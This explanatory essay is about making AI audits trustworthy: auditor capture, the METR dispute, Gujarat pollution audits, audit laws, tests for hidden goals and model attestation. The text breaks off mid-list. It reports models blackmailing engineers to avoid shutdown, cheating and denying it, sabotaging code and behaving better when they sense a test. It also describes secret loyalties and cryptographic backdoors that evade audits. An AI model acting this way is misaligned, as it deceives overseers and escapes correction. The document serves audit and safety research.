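Payment is the most obvious way a developer can influence its auditor. An auditor who writes a harsh report about a paying client may lose the next contract, and both sides know this without anyone making a threat.

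A company that chooses its own auditor can get a lenient audit even if every auditor is honest. Suppose ten firms offer to check a developer's claim, and some are sincerely more lenient than others. The developer can hire the most lenient one, which gives the other nine a reason to become more lenient.

Social ties are harder to see than financial ones. An auditor who shares an office, a circle of friends and a worldview with a company's staff may give them the benefit of the doubt without realizing it. A company can also withdraw an evaluator's access. This is a threat even to an evaluator that takes no money, because its research and influence may depend on seeing things other outsiders can't.

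Finally, an evaluator who hopes to work at the company next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it. AI evaluators are especially exposed to this conflict of interest. For the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. The developer would like to hire anyone with that expertise.

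Closing one of these routes leaves the others open. An evaluator can refuse every payment and still have friends at the company.

### The dispute over METR

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, he named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Four days later, the blogger SE Gyges attacked the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) and concluded that METR is not a meaningful check. Bank supervisors work for the government and can have people prosecuted, whereas METR is a nonprofit that works at Anthropic by invitation.

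The charge Gyges considers most serious is about social ties. In a passage Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research center, Constellation, which also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audit would have a conflict. METR's disclosure is too general to show outsiders whether the people it sent to Anthropic have such a conflict. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. That would be cheap, and METR should probably do it even if it thinks the charge is unfair.

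METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. A small team can find the weak points in a risk report, but it could not keep track of everything Anthropic does, and checking a promise to slow down would require something closer to that.

Gyges also objects that METR, which refuses cash from AI companies, accepts free model usage from them, as it did for its November assessment. Gyges estimates that this usage is worth millions of dollars and considers METR too professional to resell it, but says an organization that accepts it is not independent. Evaluators do have to run models to study them, but a donor could pay for the usage at the normal price, which would leave Anthropic with one less gift to withdraw. Free usage on that scale is also in some tension with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators not depend on the company.

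Gyges also questions METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of nonprofit work on AI, and according to Gyges its primary funders are investors in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, but points to a recent $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

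The suspicion about RAND adds little. An accountant would want to know if the original donors in a chain of grants gain when Anthropic does well, whatever those donors intended. But the conflict is much weaker than that of an auditor paid by its client, since a harsh report on Anthropic wouldn't obviously lose METR its next grant.

METR's lack of authority may be the most important of Gyges's objections, though Gyges puts it last and calls it the least of them. METR could hire more people, disclose its ties and pay for its own usage, but it can't give itself a right of access to a developer. Anthropic's later decision to give up its veto over the November reports partly answered the criticism, but no outside body can make Anthropic renew the arrangement.

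METR had described its role more modestly than Amodei did. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it had earlier written that it did not intend to claim to have audited anything or to be providing "meaningful oversight or accountability", and it described its work on GPT-4 and an early Claude as informal pilots. This weakens Gyges's accusation that METR was complicit in a false comparison by not correcting it, although the statement came before anyone proposed to embed METR at Anthropic. Gyges also wrote before METR published its autumn reports, which included unflattering findings about Anthropic. Anthropic has named evaluators besides METR, and having more of them would help if they have different friends and funders.

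Two academics made related objections in Scientific American. Chiodo told Krywko that Amodei had "an extremely naive interpretation" of what the work involves. He thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he worries that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to Friday drinks will come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

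Chiodo's two points conflict, since auditors who talk to staff every day will get to like some of them. A partial solution is to have some auditors work inside the company and collect evidence, while colleagues who never meet its staff interpret it and write the report.

Chiodo and Edwards also object to redaction. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". One existing safeguard is to have the evaluator assess the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it had the unredacted original and judged the removals by their scope, Anthropic's stated reasons, the balance with society's interest in transparency, and whether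 they were material. This tells readers a lot only if they already trust METR, because they have to rely on its judgment of the redactions too.

### The Gujarat experiment

Nobody has measured how much capture distorts AI audits. The best evidence on what changes an auditor's behavior comes from factories in western India.

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its dirtier industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit. The plant hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the state regulator. Under the rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (under $500) for an audit, well below the cost of taking the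 measurements properly, which suggests some auditors weren't taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
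- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings (back-checks). Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more.

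At the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants audited under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual air and water pollution.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors placed just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that back-checks found there | 19% | 14% |
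| Readings over the limit, all pollutants, according to back-checks | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, all pollutants, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

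We can use these figures to estimate how strongly an auditor's pass indicated that a reading was within the limit. If auditors seldom failed readings within the limit, they passed about 65% of those over it under the old rules and about 14% under the new ones. By the formula for updating on a pass, someone who gave a reading a 20% chance of being within the limit should have raised this to about 28% after a pass under the old rules, and to about 64% after a pass under the new ones.

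The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to be penalized by the regulator. A plant at more than ten times the limit faced a closure warning or the loss of its electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for a plant just over the limit.

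Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them produced the results. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. The researchers also warn that two years may be too short to see the back-checkers start colluding with the auditors. Gujarat nonetheless adopted new guidelines that required random assignment and double-checking, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from J-PAL, the research center behind the study. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, reports that the regulator also acted on the advice to pay auditors a predetermined fee.

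### What carries over to AI

The same people gave different answers under different rules, so in the METR dispute, whether METR's staff are honest or Anthropic's founders mean well may matter less than it seems. A good system would get usable reports from auditors of ordinary honesty.

Gujarat's old rules also show that formal safeguards can achieve little when the client still hires the auditor. Auditors had to be certified, faced a limit on repeat business and could lose their licenses, yet they passed most of the readings that should have failed.

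Back-checks would be much harder to copy in AI audits. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, typically ten days later, and expect a similar reading. No comparable instrument exists for detecting whether a developer trained a model toward a concealed goal. A second team could still repeat, without warning, a random fifth of the more measurable checks, such as how many chips ran a job or whether a file the company showed the auditor matches the one on its servers. Repeating a judgment that the risk is "low" wouldn't be useful, because two honest teams might disagree.

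Random assignment also depends on having enough independent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment. Only a handful of organizations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and if they share funders and an office building, choosing among them at random changes very little. Learning how a large AI company works also takes far longer than a day's visit to a textile factory. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know the client is costly, but this gives friendships more time to form. They cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their experiment tested whether better incentives could overcome such ties, but its auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, so it is weak evidence about evaluators who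 spend eleven weeks inside a company.

A final difference is that Gujarat's regulator could punish plants for what the auditors found. In the year before the study, it cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. If nobody can punish an AI developer for what an audit finds, more truthful reports may inform the public but give the developer much less reason to change.

### Comparing the remedies

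To address the payment problem, developers could pay a levy into a pooled fund, which would pay auditors a fixed fee whatever they found. METR already takes no fee, so its main gain would be the ability to buy its own model usage. But if the developers appoint the fund's board, they will still be choosing the auditor, though collectively. Public funding avoids this but depends on the government, which may reassure few doubters if they see the government as friendly to the industry.

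Assigning auditors by public lottery removes the developer's choice, and even people who trust nobody in the industry can watch the draw and see that the company didn't pick its auditor. They can't tell from the draw whether the candidates were any good. Companies would object, with some reason, to showing their most valuable secrets to an auditor they didn't choose. Letting each company reject one or two candidates, publicly and with reasons, would meet part of that objection.

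In 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act placed auditors of public companies under a private nonprofit overseer. Duflo and colleagues explain that this body decides who may perform audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, and the act didn't require them to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the US markets regulator testified in favor of requiring it.

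An overseer of AI auditors could read the unredacted evidence, check for conflicts of interest and ban auditors who had become too lenient with developers. For a regulator, this may be the most valuable remedy, because it addresses several ways auditors can be captured and punishes individual failures. People who suspect bad faith will still ask who appointed the overseer.

A cooling-off period might require an evaluator to wait two years before joining a company they had audited, and a former employee to wait as long before auditing it. This is easy to write into a contract, and outsiders can easily check it against public career histories. It would also shrink a small pool of experts, because a two-year ban from the industry's best-paid jobs is a lot to ask of someone on a nonprofit salary. Whoever funds the audits would probably have to pay for the waiting time. Forced rotation would shrink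 the pool too, and Gujarat's three-year limit didn't keep its auditors truthful.

Letting critics nominate an inspector is the remedy aimed most directly at distrust. Suppose a company's opponents choose an inspector so hostile that he or she would pass only 50% of honest developers and 10% of dishonest ones. A pass would be five times as likely for an honest developer as for a dishonest one, so it would raise a listener's belief that the developer is honest from 20% to about 56%. That is a larger increase than a typical audit can produce in someone who suspects the developer has captured the auditor. A fail would lower the belief only to about 12%, because people would discount it as bias.

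These figures are invented, but they suggest why a company confident of its record might want at least one opponent on the team. The obvious risk is a leak, so the nominee could sign the same nondisclosure agreement as everyone else, with one extra right to state publicly whether they dissent from the report. Like any other auditor, the nominee might also be won over by friendly colleagues, and their former allies would then stop believing them. No AI developer seems to have tried this idea.

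### The White House accord

None of these remedies appears in the main federal arrangement, an accord on "super intelligence" that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed with the White House on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

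Gyges had already argued that societies mostly let an industry regulate itself where government control would threaten free speech, as with age ratings for films and video games. Unlike some AI developers, those industries don't tell the public that their products may threaten human survival. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

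The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

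A company can therefore meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract, and no deadline is set for the auditor to finish. Oddly, the auditor may also arrive a month before the company has settled the standards for the controls to be audited. That could be an advantage if the auditor gets to criticize the drafts, but an auditor who helps write the standards will then be checking its own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai heads Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits and so stands to gain from stricter rules, but her reading of the accord seems sound. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its safeguards, agree on a narrow scope and publish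 a favorable report. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, work to defined criteria and have the quality of their work independently reviewed. These measures would let readers see a conflict of interest, but the developer would still choose and pay the assessor.

### State laws on audits

Some US states have gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory or deciding who may sell them. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarizes laws that three states enacted in 2026. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on some of the ones it summarizes.

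The most direct requirement is Illinois's SB 315, which obliges developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent third-party audit every year. It also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. A developer can dismiss its auditor but must still be audited every year. This removes part of the threat METR faces, which is that Anthropic could stop inviting it.

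California concentrated on the auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for "independent verification organizations." AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Depending on how the state defines an audit, an inspector nominated by critics might also have to register first. Virginia is at an earlier stage, with HB 797 directing a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors and to recommend a law, which legislators may consider in early 2027.

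The Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work like the big accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the accounts they approve. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after Enron, as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor. But the risk to its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving Enron's books. Under the provisions the group describes, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and Gujarat had a licensing system too. California's register could do more if the state used it to investigate auditors and remove the lenient ones, as the overseer of US accountants can. For that, the state would need its own way to find out that an audit was wrong.

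## Testing a model for undisclosed goals

Outsiders have to trust an auditor's report, but anyone with an account can question a finished model, compare its answers with the developer's published goals and tell others what they find. A developer that secretly trained a model to favor its own products, a government or a politician would benefit only if the model acted on that goal, and those actions might reveal it.

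### Intention, reward and behavior

People who ask whether a company "made its AI biased" are usually asking what the developer intended, what the training rewarded, and what the model does. The answers can differ. Suppose a chatbot recommends its maker's products more often than they deserve. The developer may have told graders to prefer such answers. The graders may instead have liked the products and scored those answers higher without being told to. Or the model may have picked up the habit in pretraining, from thousands of the company's press releases. A customer would see the same behavior in each case, but the developer would have lied about its training goal only if it had told graders to prefer those answers.

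Testing a finished model shows only what it does, so a test can refute the claim that the model is even-handed but not the claim that its developer tried to make it so.

The most worrying deliberate case is a secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) say a model has a secret loyalty if it covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organization while appearing to operate normally. They call the loyalty narrow if the model acts on it only under certain conditions.

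### Ways to look for a hidden goal

Most testers begin with a model's behavior, which they can compare with its published goals. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), for example, sets out goals for Claude. To test for favoritism, a tester can send pairs of requests that differ only in the name of a company, country or politician. For instance, the tester might ask for a summary of a lawsuit against the model's maker, then repeat the request with a competitor's name in place of the maker's.

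Asking the model about its own conduct is much less informative. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Behavioral tests are much better at finding common habits than rare ones. If a hidden goal affects one conversation in 10,000, a tester who samples 1,000 ordinary conversations has less than a 10% chance of including an affected one. The tester would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance. The tester also has to recognize the effect, which is hard when it is as subtle as a slightly slanted summary of a trade dispute.

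An investigator who can search the training data doesn't need to guess what would trigger the behavior. Lamerton and Roger had a Claude model read samples of 100 training conversations and rate how concerning each one was. The model found the planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they were more common. This is encouraging, but the planted examples showed a model encouraging extreme acts such as political violence. Examples that teach a model to describe a product a little too warmly would look much more innocent. The search also requires the complete data, which only the developer has.

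Investigators can also look inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations, which can carry information that never appears in its answer. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into simpler features that researchers can label with topics, such as AI regulation. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. Anthropic has also developed natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes activations in words and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description contained a lot of information. But the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so investigators should treat them as leads.

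Developers increasingly need such tools. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers worry about losing the ability to catch problems by reading what a model writes, because more of its thinking now happens outside its written reasoning.

A tool built from a model can inherit the model's faults. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues trained one activation oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other fixation but tended to miss its own. If a developer plants a goal early in training and an auditor builds an oracle from the resulting model, the oracle may miss that goal. The auditor would need to start from a model without the planted goal, and may have no way of knowing which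 models qualify.

### Experiments with planted goals

Researchers can measure how well these methods work by planting a goal in a model and asking others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced a blind version of this test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue high scores in unintended ways (reward hacking) and to conceal that objective. Four teams with different tools and access then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Lamerton and Roger add that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but direct questioning under realistic conditions never did.

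The experiment showed that outsiders can discover a concealed goal, but it included only one model and four teams, too few to establish how often they would. Three of the four teams succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle bias toward self-promotion or a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Further training made the models much less likely to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and listed ten guesses after each run. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

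| What the agent could use | Runs in which it found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus results from a standard set of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus adjustments to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

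Some extra tools made the agent perform worse. The honesty adjustments often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A confession is therefore not very reliable evidence of a hidden goal.

The agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion through ordinary chat, because these appear in many everyday answers, but it did badly with behaviors that depend on the topic. One model was skeptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. The agent succeeded on this model in one run out of 16 with ordinary chat, eight with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. Tools that read a model's internals can therefore help a lot in particular cases, although on average they did worse than the best tools that only supplied text.

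Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a model with a real hidden goal would resemble.

These figures are not the detection rate of a real audit. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to work out which were true. Every model had a planted behavior and the agent was looking for one, so the experiment doesn't measure how often it would accuse an honest developer. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better.

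Even the best result, taken at face value, should move a doubter only modestly. In the small model of persuasion, a listener who is initially 20% confident that the developer is honest, and sees a 10% chance of capture, would become about 33% confident after a pass from a test with a 58% detection rate, or about 23% confident if the detection rate were 22%.

Narrow loyalties are even harder to detect. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to encourage users toward extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when a user seemed to hold suitable extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations that met this condition and almost never otherwise. The researchers then tested the models with five fixed sets of questions and prompts, giving the auditor different amounts of prior knowledge.

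An auditor who didn't know the politician's name found no sign of the loyalty in more than 3,000 responses from seven versions of the model, even when the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. Knowing the name helped somewhat, but the best result was 17%, from questioning one model directly, and most combinations of method and model still revealed nothing. An automated auditor that held longer conversations also failed to distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones unless it knew almost everything about the loyalty in advance.

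The study tested a single scenario on fairly small models, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But it suggests that a suspicion is far easier to test when it names a beneficiary. A tester would know where to start with "this model favors the company's largest investor" but would have almost nothing to go on with "this model has a hidden agenda."

Less subtle goals are easier to catch. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a January 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, tested the company's audits on models trained to sabotage it openly. A developer trying to deceive the public would presumably avoid giving a model such an obvious goal.

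### Triggers that no feasible test can find

Better tools may raise these success rates, but there is a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, so that anyone with the secret key can turn a refusal into an approval by making a tiny change to the application, perhaps to the last digits of the requested amount.

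They proved two results. The more general one covers a tester who can send the model any inputs but can't look inside. A dishonest developer can use digital signatures, a cryptographic method for proving who wrote a message, to add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). Without the developer's secret key, no tester with realistic computing power could find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes that nobody can feasibly forge the signatures.

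The other result covers a tester with full access to the model's weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two kinds of simple model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. The developer can run the correct training procedure on the correct data and tamper only with the random numbers it uses. Telling the altered model from a clean one would then require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove this for large language models, and left open whether it extends to other popular training methods.

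A test that finds nothing, however long it runs, cannot rule out a trigger that a determined developer has hidden with cryptography. This is a serious problem for anyone worried about a few high-stakes uses, such as government work that relies on the model.

Hidden backdoors are a less serious problem for many of the suspicions that ordinary users have. They stay hidden because the inputs that activate them almost never occur by chance. A developer who wants to nudge millions of customers toward its products can't rely on such a trigger, because the model has to promote the products in ordinary conversations, where testers can also see it. Testers can therefore estimate the most that a model could favor its maker on average in typical use, even though they can't show that it has no hidden trigger.

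### When the model recognizes the tester

A test is also less informative if the model treats the tester differently from everyone else. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues measured this in a study that the research group Transluce published in August 2026. Some AI products give the model the user's email address, so the researchers gave Claude the same tasks while varying the user's identity across 280 people. These were split evenly among famous people in AI, unknown people at the same organizations, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans.

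On average, the differences were small. With famous people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would in an ethical dilemma. It was also 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale.

A few people produced much larger effects. Zhong and colleagues ranked all 280 identities by the size of the change, and safety and alignment researchers made up only 23 of them but eight of the top ten. For Amanda Askell, a lead author of Claude's constitution, Claude's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, and 14 points more likely to treat such requests from the linguist Emily Bender that way.

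The effect also appeared in models other than Claude. Of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident when the user appeared to be Askell, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning (under 1% of cases in the main experiment), so an auditor who read only the reasoning would usually miss the change.

Zhong and colleagues doubt that the companies trained this in deliberately. If they are right, it is an example of a behavior that developers didn't disclose because they never intended it. A well-known evaluator's audit results may differ slightly from what an ordinary customer gets.

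Models may also recognize that they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' conduct in OpenAI's safety tests with their conduct in similar real use. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects.

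An experiment on a newer model had a different result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% after a line of text described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line barely changed the cheating rate of the earlier Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The two findings may be compatible, because the added line partly revealed what the test was for. The experiment took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.

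Developers could help by publishing how much a model's awareness of being tested changes their results. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internals connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company said little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, so readers can't tell how much to discount a good result.

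### Honest training can miss its goal

If a tester finds a model acting against its developer's published goals, bad faith is only one possible explanation, because training is imprecise even when the developer is honest.

In experiments, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have wanted this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traces the behavior largely to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chat conversations, while in the experiments the model acted as an agent and used tools. In that unfamiliar setting, the model seems to have fallen back on what it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

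Training the model on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in situations similar to the tests cut the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons cut it to about 3%. But training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. Training on conversations in which the model advised a *user* about an ethical dilemma produced the same improvement on the original tests with a small fraction of the data, and also improved the results of a separate audit.

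An honest developer could therefore train a model until it passed a test, report the pass accurately, and still have a model that misbehaves elsewhere. Something like this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies of the tests. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) has since documented leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

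Later training can also undo earlier training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in similar situations, but that this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later training. The two studies used different models and methods, so both may be right, but a developer evidently can't assume that the effects of training will last. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

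All of these researchers worked at or with AI companies, which benefit from an innocent explanation when their models misbehave. A skeptic could reasonably object that companies could use "the training didn't generalize" to excuse anything. But the evidence is also embarrassing for the companies that published it, and no company would gain by secretly training a model to blackmail its own engineers.

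A fault in a model is evidence of bad faith only to the extent that it would be more likely if the developer were dishonest. Blackmail, sabotage and careless mistakes are weak evidence, because they also occur in models whose developers were trying to prevent them. Stronger evidence would be a model that consistently favors its developer on many topics and across several versions. Graders' preferences could still explain that bias, so the developer's response matters too. A developer that investigates a public complaint and fixes the bias looks much better than one that leaves a profitable fault in place for a year.

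### What anyone can test

Members of the public can test for habits that appear in everyday use, such as praising the model's maker, criticizing one government more readily than another, flattering users, or refusing requests that the model's published specification allows. *AuditBench* gives some grounds for optimism, because its agent's basic setup reliably found self-promotion using only abilities that people have in a chat interface.

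A useful test takes some care but little expertise. The tester should write down the claim and the prompts beforehand, swap the company names in the prompts, start a new conversation each time, and hide the names from whoever scores the answers. A single screenshot proves very little, because a model's answers vary. If a model favors its maker in 80% of close comparisons instead of the expected 50%, about 40 answers to each version of the question will usually reveal it. Detecting a rate of 60% takes about 400 answers to each version.

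Running the same prompts on competing models also helps. If they all favor the same company, its products may be better, or the models may have learned from similar text. If many volunteers run the test from their own accounts, the model is less likely to be responding to one well-known tester.

Professional auditors have better tools, but people who run a test themselves don't have to worry that the tester is captured. Suppose someone who gives a developer a 20% chance of being honest runs a test with a detection rate of 35.5%, the figure for ordinary chat in *AuditBench*. If the model passes, their belief that the developer is honest would rise to about 27%. A much better professional audit would raise it to only 26% if they thought there was a 60% chance that the auditor was captured. This comparison favors the amateur, who may be less thorough than an agent that makes ten guesses, but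 it shows how much a distrustful person can gain by running the test themselves.

Users with ordinary access can't search the training data, read activations or rule out a rare trigger, however hard they try. In a chat product, they also can't easily tell a trained habit from the effect of hidden instructions that the developer adds to each conversation. They can show that a product is biased, which may be what its customers most need to know, but they can't show who, if anyone, intended the bias.

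## Proving which model is running

A developer could pass an audit with one model and then serve a different one, and customers would have no simple way to notice. There are three main ways to detect such a swap: a chip can sign a record of the software it loaded, the developer can supply a mathematical proof with each answer that the audited model produced it, or outsiders can compare the service's answers with those of a known copy of the audited model.

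### How a model can change after an audit

Most substitutions are probably motivated by money. A company that resells access to many models can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives this example, along with an attacker who tampers with answers on their way to the user. Reading the answers is an unreliable way to detect a substitution, because a cheaper model also writes well most of the time. According to Blanco's *FlashProve* (2026), Anthropic also describes a stranger possibility, in which a more advanced AI system replaces the approved model and poses as it to avoid safety filters.

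A developer can also leave the model unchanged and alter its input, settings or output. The blogger Grace Kind lists four things a customer would want to confirm: that the model received the text they sent, that it ran with the settings they chose, that it was the model they asked for, and that they received the answer it produced. If a developer added a hidden instruction to recommend its own products, a check of the weights alone would find nothing wrong, because the weights would still be the ones the auditor examined.

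A product name can cover several models, as GPT-5's did, but a developer can identify a specific model by publishing a hash of its weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one number in the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that produces the same string. Publishing the string is a cryptographic commitment, because it commits the developer to one file without revealing the file's contents. If an auditor hashes the weights they tested and gets the published string, the match shows that the audit covered that file.

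*The unverifiable model trust optimisation*, from aneralabs, explains that a published hash of a model's weights doesn't prove that the developer used those weights for a particular request. The developer could publish the correct hash and run a different model.

### Attestation

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Attestation uses it to connect the fingerprint to the running machine:

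1. As the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of each piece of software it loads. The weights can be among them.
2. The chip signs these hashes with a secret key that only it should hold. The signature also covers a fresh random number from the user, so nobody can reuse an old one.
3. The user's device checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate.
4. The device then compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

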